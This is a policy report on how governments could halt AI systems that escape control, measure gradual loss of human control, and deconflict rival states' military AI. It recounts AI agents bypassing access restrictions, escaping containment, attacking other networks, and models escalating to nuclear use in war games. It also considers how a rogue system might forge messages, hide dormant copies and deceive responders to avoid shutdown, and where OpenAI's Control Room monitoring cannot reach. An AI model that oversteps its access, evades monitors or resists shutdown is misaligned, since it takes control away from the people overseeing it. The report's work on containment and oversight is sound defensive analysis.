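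Both sides would also have to be confident they were talking to people. A system trying to avoid shutdown would benefit from forging a message that the problem was under control, or an alarm that sent a rival government after the wrong target. One defence would be codes that officials exchange in person beforehand, which foreign ministries or national AI authorities would have to keep on equipment the AI systems could not reach.

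Current reporting rules work on a slower timescale. According to Zhang and colleagues, California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice allows two days where an incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. These reports go to the developer's own regulator, and news may take far longer to reach other countries. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 and that the Australian authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records.

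### Halting systems in several countries

OpenAI has since described a much faster way to stop its own models. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research infrastructure, and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring software sends the suspect job's identification number to Control Room, and the software that runs the model refuses that job's next request if the job no longer has permission. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the default is to refuse every request. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate shutdown procedures.

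OpenAI also has a circuit-breaker in Gruetzemacher's sense. It now trains its frontier models offline, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Control Room works because every job needs permission from one company's software. A stolen or escaped copy running on someone else's computers wouldn't need that permission, so Control Room couldn't stop it. OpenAI also couldn't use the system to stop a Chinese developer's model, and no international arrangement provides a comparable way to do so. The Paris Declaration doesn't close this gap, since developers promise shutdown mechanisms only for operations within their own control.

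A joint shutdown would probably have to consist of many national ones. Each government would need a current register of large AI systems and data centres, legal power to order a halt, and a tested way for operators, including cloud providers, to carry it out. Governments could agree on the order of events and on how each would show the others that it had complied. They would not have to give anyone a switch to shut down computers in other countries, which would be dangerous to build because someone could misuse it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't work out the international part, but he points out that if an AI system is running in several countries, no single government can contain it without cooperating with the others or violating their sovereignty.

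Containment targets whatever the AI needs to keep operating. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power, roughly in order of how much shutting each one down would harm people. Containment may have to expand abruptly from data centres to the rest of the list. A system confined to one data centre is a local problem, but one that has spread further is unlikely to have stopped at two or three.

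If halting particular systems fails, the remaining options are drastic. Gruetzemacher describes a 2025 RAND assessment in which Michael Vermeer considers three global options: specialised AI tools that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources, a shutdown of the internet, and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer considered a complete global network shutdown particularly difficult and was unsure whether the competing tools could keep up with the rogue system. Gruetzemacher adds that a tool built to hunt the rogue system would probably have to be just as unconstrained, so using it would mean releasing a second system that people might not control. He thinks a partial network shutdown could still disrupt a rogue AI, although copies would probably continue to spread. The pulses would destroy much of what the response was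 meant to protect. All three options are poor substitutes for a halt in the first hours, which gives rival governments a reason to cooperate early even if they barely trust each other.

### Removing the threat and restarting

Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI could leave dormant copies on ordinary devices, deceive the people trying to remove it, or start running again when networks are back online. He therefore wants investigators to neutralise the threat before they relax containment. The surest method would be to replace the affected computers and network equipment, but he doubts that anyone would pay for this unless the disaster had been near-existential.

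Coordination between countries matters at least as much during reconnection as during the halt itself. If one country reconnects too soon, a surviving copy of the AI could again reach all the others. Governments would need a common test for declaring machines clean, and it would have to come from specialists whom each government already trusted. Data centre operators would need a restricted mode in which technicians could examine their equipment before restoring full service. Gruetzemacher suggests designing such modes specifically for loss of control incidents.

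OpenAI's pause gives a small example of a careful restart. After the September escape, it suspended training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. According to TechSpot, it planned to resume only after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing, and it decided to begin a new run rather than keep training the escaped model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the escape, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It also says that documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration.

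OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack its containment. The testing was worthwhile because the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

In this case the company harmed by the delay also decided when to end it. Between rivals, whoever restarts first gains time on everyone else, so each has a reason to declare its machines clean early. The conditions for restarting therefore belong in the original agreement, before anyone knows who would benefit from a delay. Companies may not be able to settle these conditions among themselves. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's chief executive helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit when he backed a call from Anthropic's chief executive for slower development.

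Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare supplies of food, medicine and back-up power, partly because leaders are more likely to authorise a harsh shutdown in time if they expect people to survive it.

### How long would all this take?

The following budget covers the steps up to the halt for two governments that act one after the other. The figures are illustrative. The last step optimistically assumes that both countries have a system as fast as OpenAI's.

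| Step | Minutes without preparation | Minutes with preparation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection | 20 | 20 |
| First state's verification | 60 | 60 |
| Authorisation | 45 | 5 |
| Contact with the other state | 15 | 15 |
| Other state's own verification | 60 | 10 |
| Execution | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **201** | **111** |

Leaders can prepare by authorizing a duty officer to order certain halts without first consulting the cabinet. The two governments can also agree in advance on what evidence a warning should contain and in what form, so that the one receiving it can check logs in a familiar format instead of starting its own investigation. These changes save 90 minutes and require no new technology.

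Human verification takes 120 of the 201 minutes in the first column and 70 of the 111 in the second, or about 60% of each total. A faster off switch would barely change either total. But if the switch failed and execution took 150 minutes, as the failed stop did at OpenAI, the prepared total would rise from 111 to 260 minutes. Governments would have to test their halts regularly to keep the time saved by their other preparations.

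Some superhuman systems could do all they needed in much less than 111 minutes, and Gruetzemacher accepts that certain incidents could move faster than people can decide. But the developer doesn't have to wait for the whole chain. Under OpenAI's August targets, an alert should go out within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the activity after another 30 unless they can show that the alarm is false. With Control Room, the local halt could then come about an hour after monitoring first picked up the activity, or sooner if an automatic stop worked. The 111 minutes apply to copies that have already reached another country.

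Governments could shorten that part too by sending a provisional warning as soon as the alert arrives. The other state could then start its checks while the first was still doing its own, which would cut the prepared total to 86 minutes at best. But more false alarms would go abroad, and the recipient might stop taking the warnings seriously.

Not every fast takeover unfolds in minutes. In the *AI 2027* scenario, people had about three months to act, and the committee voted to continue. Verifying an hour faster would have made no difference, but a prior commitment to pause on such evidence might have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* also says that loss of control would probably not happen overnight, though it might develop gradually and then suddenly. A fictional scenario and a forecast are weak grounds for assuming that states will have time to act, but they do show that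 a response that takes hours could be useful in some of the cases people worry about.

In the fastest cases, most of the protection has to be in place before anyone raises the alarm. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an AI system's tools, resources and permissions to what its task requires, and looking for ways in which one failure could spread to other systems. Limits on access determine how far an AI can get in 111 minutes. OpenAI's research model had to find a gap in the company's filters to ask a chatbot a question, while an agent with administrator rights at a power company would already be past such filters.

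## What would countries have to measure together to notice gradual loss of control?

Every step in the response to a fast takeover depends on an alert, but gradual loss of control might never produce one, because each change is too small to count as an incident. For example, a tax office buys software that drafts its decisions, or a law firm stops hiring trainees. Each change saves money or time, and most of the people affected may welcome it. Ordinary statistics might look good too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that crime could fall and public services could improve while people's influence shrinks.

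To notice gradual loss of control, a government would have to measure the same things every year. It would also need other countries' figures, since its own would cover only part of the trend. For example, a company might close an office in one country, run the AI that replaces the staff in a second and book the profit in a third. The first country would record some lost jobs, and the other two would record growth.

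A *shared indicator* is a quantity that several countries measure in the same way at regular intervals. Governments have not agreed on a set of shared indicators for people's control over decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND study (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), found no widely accepted metrics for tracking how human decision-making erodes. Plausible candidates exist, and some would need little new data.

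### Work and income

Labour's share of national income is the easiest measure to start with, because statistical offices already calculate it. In the United States it has hardly changed for more than a century, so a lasting fall would stand out. But it would probably be a late sign. Employers can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone, so hiring in the jobs most exposed to AI should change sooner. Payroll records and job advertisements would show this. Hiring also falls in recessions, so statisticians would have to compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones in the same country.

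Countries would also need a common list of jobs exposed to AI, which would soon go out of date. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that 49% of jobs could use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. Statisticians would miss newly exposed jobs if they kept the old list, but updating it every year would mean they were no longer following the same group of workers. They could publish results from both lists to show how much of a change comes from updating the list.

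High exposure to AI doesn't mean that people are losing their jobs or their say in how they do them. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, regularly reports how often people use Claude to automate tasks and how often they collaborate with it. Automation was more common in one report, but by November 2025 collaboration was again more common on Claude's consumer service. Someone who read only one of those reports could have misjudged the trend.

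Kulveit and colleagues would measure AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These figures would be better evidence of control than wages are, but collecting them would require new surveys.

### Research on AI itself

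AI companies already publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. In April 2026, AI generated 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude writes 90% of the code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software firm Sonar, the average estimate for 2025 was 42%. Sonar's question also counted code that AI had "significantly assisted", which should have raised its figure, so the gap must come mainly from the figures covering different people and periods.

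The amount of code AI writes doesn't show who decides what to build. Anthropic has published a measure that comes closer, the share of its research and development that Claude "led". Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that this share was 26% in August 2026. They point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding the result.

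They propose testing that understanding directly. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, without letting them use AI to answer. If nobody could explain the research, work that relied on it would stop until someone could. Auditors would need to check only a sample. If 10% of projects would fail, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. No leading AI company has tried the method, so nobody knows what a normal failure rate would be.

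Foreign governments would also want someone other than the company to check its figures. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain due to AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). But readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot fully check its conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

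One way around this, suggested by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, is for governments to collect sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. These figures could cover AI's use in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and how companies divide their computing power. Because there are so few leading developers, totals would still reveal some information. If a total covered three companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn the combined figure for its two rivals.

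### Decisions in government and courts

AI's influence on public decisions is harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security services. They also suggest tracking the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. Complexity is a weak indicator, since laws can become more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI.

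Moon and Boudreaux take a more exact approach, drawing on social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions. They track *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a decision between them. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power if any member left. Their three metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

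Suppose a panel of five officials grants licences by majority vote. Any three can settle a case, so there are ten possible deciding groups of three, all of them human. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one all-human group remains. If AI takes a third seat, none remain, and the three AI systems can outvote the two remaining officials. Each replacement changes only one seat, but the third ends people's power to decide a case by themselves.

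Real offices will rarely give an AI system a formal vote. More often, an official will sign what the AI has drafted, or choose from applications that it has already screened. Moon and Boudreaux call the second kind of influence agenda control. Auditors could not detect it by counting votes. They would need to see which options never reached the official.

They could also record how often officials change an AI's draft, although a low rate might mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them. Planting deliberate errors in practice cases would help show which is true. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar test that Chan and colleagues proposed for AI companies, in which an AI system receives orders to sabotage research and investigators see whether the company's safeguards catch it.

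### Reliance on AI for advice

Conversation records provide the largest body of data on how people use AI for advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgments, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that they were under surveillance, or wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

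Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. When they included moderate cases and combined all three kinds, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in those about software development.

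The evidence of a rise comes from a different sample, more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential increased. It also increased within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the rise. But people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. The study doesn't establish that severe cases became more common in ordinary use, or what caused the rise.

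Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more positively than average. Complaints and satisfaction surveys would therefore be poor ways to find the problem, and training models to win users' approval might make it worse.

Because Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations, they could not tell whether someone had stopped consulting other people or thinking problems through alone. They also studied only one company's service, but they published their classification instructions, which other companies could use on their own data.

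### Whether people could take over again

A government might use AI to draft 90% of its letters and still be in control, if its staff could write them when necessary. Sharma and colleagues make the related point that someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without necessarily losing power over their life. For a public service, the important question is whether people could run it again if they wanted to.

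Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations measure their ability to withdraw AI. A tax authority could process a random sample of returns without AI and record how many its staff completed, how accurately, and how long they took. Hospitals and power companies could run equivalent tests. Repeating the tests over several years would show whether this ability was shrinking. That is closer to the central worry than any count of how much AI people use.

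No comparable national figures exist, and they would be difficult to produce. An office might bring back retired staff for the test or choose a quiet week, and its suppliers might keep using AI. Countries would also hesitate to tell rivals which services would fail first, so they might share only a broad score for each sector.

### Standing conditions and tolerances

Once governments had figures like these, they would need a rule for when to respond. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested incident-reporting criteria on ten cases and found that rules written for single events miss *standing conditions*, which are harms that continue without a clear start or end and are spread over many people. Psychological harm from chatbots is one example. It occurs in many countries all the time, so a rule that responded to any cross-border harm would be triggered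 permanently, but governments would miss something important if the rule ignored it.

Gomez and colleagues take their solution from financial regulation. Banks expect some fraud every year, so they compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when losses pass an agreed limit, or tolerance. The Bank of England also requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. A tolerance for an AI harm would trigger action when the harm's rate, severity or distribution changed abnormally.

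Companies and regulators first need to agree on categories of harm, then continuously measure the harm in each category, and only then set tolerances. Gomez and colleagues cite Basel II, a set of international banking rules, as evidence that the categories have to come first, because banks could not monitor tolerances until they reported losses in the same categories.

AI companies have not reached that stage. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic's similar figure of 0.076% isn't comparable, because OpenAI counted users, Anthropic counted conversations, and they were looking for different things. Even for the same behaviour, the choice of unit could change the result twentyfold. Suppose everyone has 20 conversations a week and 0.076% of all conversations are severe. If these are scattered at random, about 1.5% of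 users will have at least one. If they all come from people whose every conversation is severe, only 0.076% of users will.

Tolerances can also miss slow trends. If regulators respond only to annual rises above 10% and reset the baseline each year, a harm that grows by 5% a year will never trigger a response, even though it will be 63% more common after ten years. To notice gradual loss of control, regulators have to keep the original baseline for many years or set an absolute limit as well. Gomez and colleagues allow for both sustained increases and fixed thresholds.

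### How small a change could regulators detect?

Suppose the baseline is 0.8 severe cases per 1,000 conversations, close to the rate Sharma and colleagues found for distorted beliefs. A sample of 1.5 million conversations would contain about 1,200 cases. For rare events, the sampling error is roughly the square root of the count, or about 35 cases here.

If the true rate rose by 10%, the next sample would contain about 1,320 cases. The extra 120 is more than three times the sampling error. Chance affects both samples, so a stricter comparison uses the error in the difference between them, which is about 50 cases, and a rise of 120 still stands out. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, regulators would expect 80 cases with an error of about 9, so a 10% rise would add only 8 cases and would not stand out.

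These calculations treat every conversation as independent. The real error would be larger, because one person in difficulty might have dozens of similar conversations. But differences in method could easily matter more than chance:

| Reason for the change | Effect on a count of 1,200 |
|---|---:|
| Typical sampling error | 35 either way |
| True rate rises by 10% | 120 more |
| Classifier wrongly flags one extra harmless conversation in 10,000 | 150 more |
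| A company's looser definition gives 1.0 case per 1,000 | 300 more |

A company that updated its classifier could therefore create an apparent increase larger than the real one regulators were looking for. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of their main classifier's answers were within one severity level of human ratings. That is good enough for a broad picture, but a classifier could meet this standard while often confusing moderate cases with severe ones.

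To fix this, companies can run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations and report the difference. They could also all classify the same test set. It would probably have to contain invented conversations, because companies cannot share private ones and Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time.

### Who could publish the results

The *International AI Safety Report* could publish a set of shared indicators fairly soon if other bodies collected the data, because it already has an international group of experts and an established place in policy discussions. It reviews existing research and does not collect statistics itself. Its 2026 edition also leaves passive loss of control out of its main definition of loss of control, although it considers labour markets and human autonomy separately.

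The UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. The UN's wide membership could help poorer countries take part in choosing the indicators. But a few companies own much of the most useful data, and the panel cannot force them to hand it over.

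The usual model for both is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments approve the summaries of its large assessments line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown. But the assessments appear only every five to seven years, which is too slow for AI. At Google, for example, AI's share of new code rose from half to three-quarters between one autumn and the following April.

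A better precedent is the climate panel's less famous work of writing the methods that countries use to calculate their own greenhouse gas emissions, so that national figures are comparable. An AI panel could write common methods for figures on labour, public decisions and tests without AI. National statistical offices would collect most of these figures, and AI safety institutes could handle the confidential ones from companies. An annual report would combine them.

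### Could governments trust the figures and act on them?

Companies and governments may try to make their figures look better. If a law limited the share of decisions that AI could make, an employer could pay someone to click "approve" all day. AI companies may currently have the opposite incentive, because a high share of AI-written code suggests to investors that they are ahead. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher who doubted that any precise limit on automated AI research would work, because making the limit more concrete would make it less relevant to the danger.

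Using several indicators reduces this problem because it is harder to distort them all at once. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI taking on more high-stakes decisions while people also find more defects in its work. Either change might be harmless alone, but together they would be a serious warning. Tests at short notice, such as running a tax office without AI for a week, would also help, because hiring people to approve decisions is much easier than making them able to do the work themselves.

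Governments will also disagree about what the figures mean. One may see automated courts as a loss of control and another as a way to clear a backlog. They can still measure how many cases a judge has examined without settling that argument. Similarly, economists find labour's share of income a useful statistic even though they disagree about why it changes.

A more serious objection is that governments may accept the figures and do nothing. Measures of democracy provide a discouraging precedent. Achilli and Labrevois-Simonetti, writing for the European Democracy Hub, note that data from V-Dem, a project that tracks democracy, clearly showed Hungary's decline in 2011 and 2012. The European Parliament did not formally declare a risk of a serious breach of EU values there until 2018. Achilli and Labrevois-Simonetti found ample evidence that officials read such data, but very little direct proof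 that it made them act.

Their examples also suggest how to make action more likely. EU SEE, a newer European monitoring system, has a fund that can quickly help civil society groups when conditions worsen, so the people who receive a warning can do something about it. Diplomats also said alerts from outside capital cities were especially useful, because they already knew what was happening in the capital.

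For AI, governments could agree on the response when they set the tolerance. For instance, if a tax office failed its test without AI two years in a row, it would have to retrain staff before automating anything else. This would cost far less than rebuilding the office after everyone who understood its work had left. Economy-wide limits on automation would be harder to keep, because a country that obeyed them could lose business to one that didn't. Shared figures would at least let each government see whether the others were keeping to the agreement.

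## What would keep rival states' AI systems from starting or widening a conflict?

Two countries' AI systems could start a fight and make it much worse within minutes. To prevent this, governments would need *deconfliction*, meaning arrangements that keep rival states' systems from colliding or being misread as attacking. Armed forces have done this for decades with ships, aircraft and missiles. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an *incident channel*, a standing line for warnings and questions about AI incidents, but they have published very little about how it will work.

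### How a conflict could start without anyone planning it

Automated defences are attractive because they react faster than people, but that speed becomes a problem when the other side's defences are just as fast. The biologist Michael Eisen described a harmless example from 2011 in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Two Amazon booksellers used software to set their prices for a biology book. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of adjustments therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the book's price reached almost $24 million.

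The same arithmetic applies to cyberattacks. If each country's system answers every attack with one that is 1.1 times as severe, each full round multiplies the severity by 1.21. After 20 rounds, the attacks are about 45 times as severe as at the start. At five seconds a round, that takes less than two minutes. The exchange dies out if the product of the two multipliers is below 1, so one country could end it alone. Answering at 0.8 times the severity would be enough against a rival that answers at 1.2, because the product is 0.96. But few governments would want a defence that always hits back more weakly than it was hit, and the severity of real attacks is hard to measure precisely. A more acceptable rule would require a person to approve any response above a fixed severity.

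A malfunction could also look like an attack. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have used far more. A faulty AI system might take harmful action itself, rather than only raise a false alarm. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American autonomous system that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military would want to tell China quickly that the system's actions were unintended. Civilian AI could cause the same confusion, and the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 might have caused an international crisis if it had attacked a Chinese bank.

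The remaining danger is fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. The political scientist James Fearon explained the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). As an invented example, suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war but would lose 15 points by fighting, so war is worth 35 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 35. Then one state learns that its rival's AI will soon be so powerful that it will have to settle for 10. Attacking now, for an expected 35, looks better than waiting. The rival could promise to go on giving it 40 after the breakthrough, which would leave both better off than war, but nothing would force the rival to keep the promise.

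A hotline can help when an AI system malfunctions, and perhaps during a fast exchange between the two states' systems if someone interrupts it. It helps much less when one state fears that the other will gain a decisive lead, because the two governments may already understand each other.

### What language models do in war games

Armed forces have begun to use language models for planning and advice, so researchers have tested which actions the models choose in a crisis. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Every turn, each model announced an action and then chose one, which could be different from the one it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

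Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave in or withdrew. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This resembles Fearon's problem, because a deadline puts a player that waits at a disadvantage.

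The choice of model also affects the advice a government gets. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven older models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Two governments that consulted the same model about the same crisis could therefore get different advice.

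In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated an earlier war game with two simple, non-technical changes that substantially reduced escalation. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

None of this is strong evidence that AI would start a real war. A model told to play a national leader may treat the crisis as a contest to win, and Payne's models had sole control of nuclear weapons, an arrangement no government has proposed. Newer models may also behave differently. But the experiments suggest that how readily a model escalates can change with its version, its instructions and whether it faces a deadline. A general who had tested his own side's AI thoroughly would still know little about how the other side's would react.

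### Tools from the Cold War

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s harassing each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which requires ships to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals. It also forbids mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels, and requires advance warning of dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies agreed to meet every year to review how it was working. The agreement put no limit on how many ships or weapons either side could have, which made it easier to sign.

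Ruhl notes that the US National Security Commission on AI suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems, and that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has pointed to the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the rivalry. An AI version could require drones to stay a set distance from crewed ships, broadcast an agreed signal, and leave the area if they lose contact with their operators. Such rules would be much harder to write for computer networks, because a captain can see where a gun is pointing, but the access that lets an intruder spy on a power grid may also let the intruder switch it off.

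*Risk reduction centres* handle routine messages. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to open one each, with staff on duty around the clock to exchange notices in a standard format. A 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. The two countries sent each other more than 25,000 notifications under New START, a later arms treaty. Russia suspended its part in that treaty in 2023 but said it would keep sending the launch notices. Regular use also shows that the equipment works and that someone is there to read messages, and it makes an unusual message easier to notice.

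Ruhl suggests that the United States and China could give each other notice of major AI training runs and of new military systems that use AI. Notice of a drone trial would work much like notice of a missile test. Notice of a training run could backfire, because a state that feared its rival was about to pull ahead would learn how long it had left to act.

Rivals can also agree on *forbidden targets*. India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, even when relations were very poor. A similar list for AI systems might include nuclear command networks, early-warning satellites and hospitals. Each military could build the list into the permissions of its cyber agents, so that an agent would need a person's approval to access anything on it. A list could show an enemy where to strike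 if the agreement failed, so governments would probably name only sites that their rivals already knew about.

### Keeping people in charge of weapons

In late 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached at the time of writing.

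Trump and Xi appear to have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a person. The second version is much narrower because it would leave out small automated actions, such as a drone's evasive turn or a reply to a cyberattack, that could build on each other within minutes. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

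On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

Neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping a promise about human control, because the relevant rules are among a military's best-kept secrets. A person with the final say could also make a terrible decision because of an AI system's mistaken warning. Petrov had a reason to doubt his computer's warning, but an officer might not look for one if the AI system had been right a thousand times before.

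### The record of hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. During the crisis, the Soviet ambassador in Washington relied on a messenger to carry his telegrams to the Western Union office. Ruhl reports that leaders later used the hotline during the Six-Day War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, among other crises. A 1971 agreement also required each side to warn the other about nuclear accidents and some planned missile launches.

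Washington and Beijing have had a hotline since 1998 and a separate one between their armed forces since 2008. The best-known success came in 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the military hotline to tell his Chinese counterpart that if the United States were going to attack, "I'm going to call you ahead of time."

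Communication between the United States and China has also failed when tensions were high. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American officials struggled to reach anyone in Beijing who would take their calls. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

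It is hard to say how much hotlines help overall because, as Ruhl points out, most crisis communications are secret and nobody can rerun history without the line. In the known cases, though, the response seems to have depended on whether the other side wanted to talk. Milley was offering reassurance to people who badly wanted it. In 2001 and 2023, officials in Beijing were angry, had an embarrassing event to explain, or needed time to agree on a position. A government whose own AI had just attacked a foreign network would be in much the same position as Beijing was then, and might well not answer.

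That suggests two modest design rules. A warning should contain enough information to be useful even if nobody replies. Duty officers should have standing permission to confirm that a message has arrived without commenting on its contents. Neither rule would help if a government cut the line to show its displeasure. Regular use might make that less likely, because the government would also lose the routine messages it relied on.

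### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the teams differed because Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, whereas Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Asia Society adds that the channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of how it was staffed.

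The new channel began as an American proposal for an alert system, which Bessent made to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls. Bessent wanted them to agree on the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. The Chinese account of the same meeting, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI in a single sentence at the end.

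Five days later, at the close of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. The White House published the American text as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it next to the text from China's State Council. The two texts are almost identical except for the name of the technology, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", or SI.

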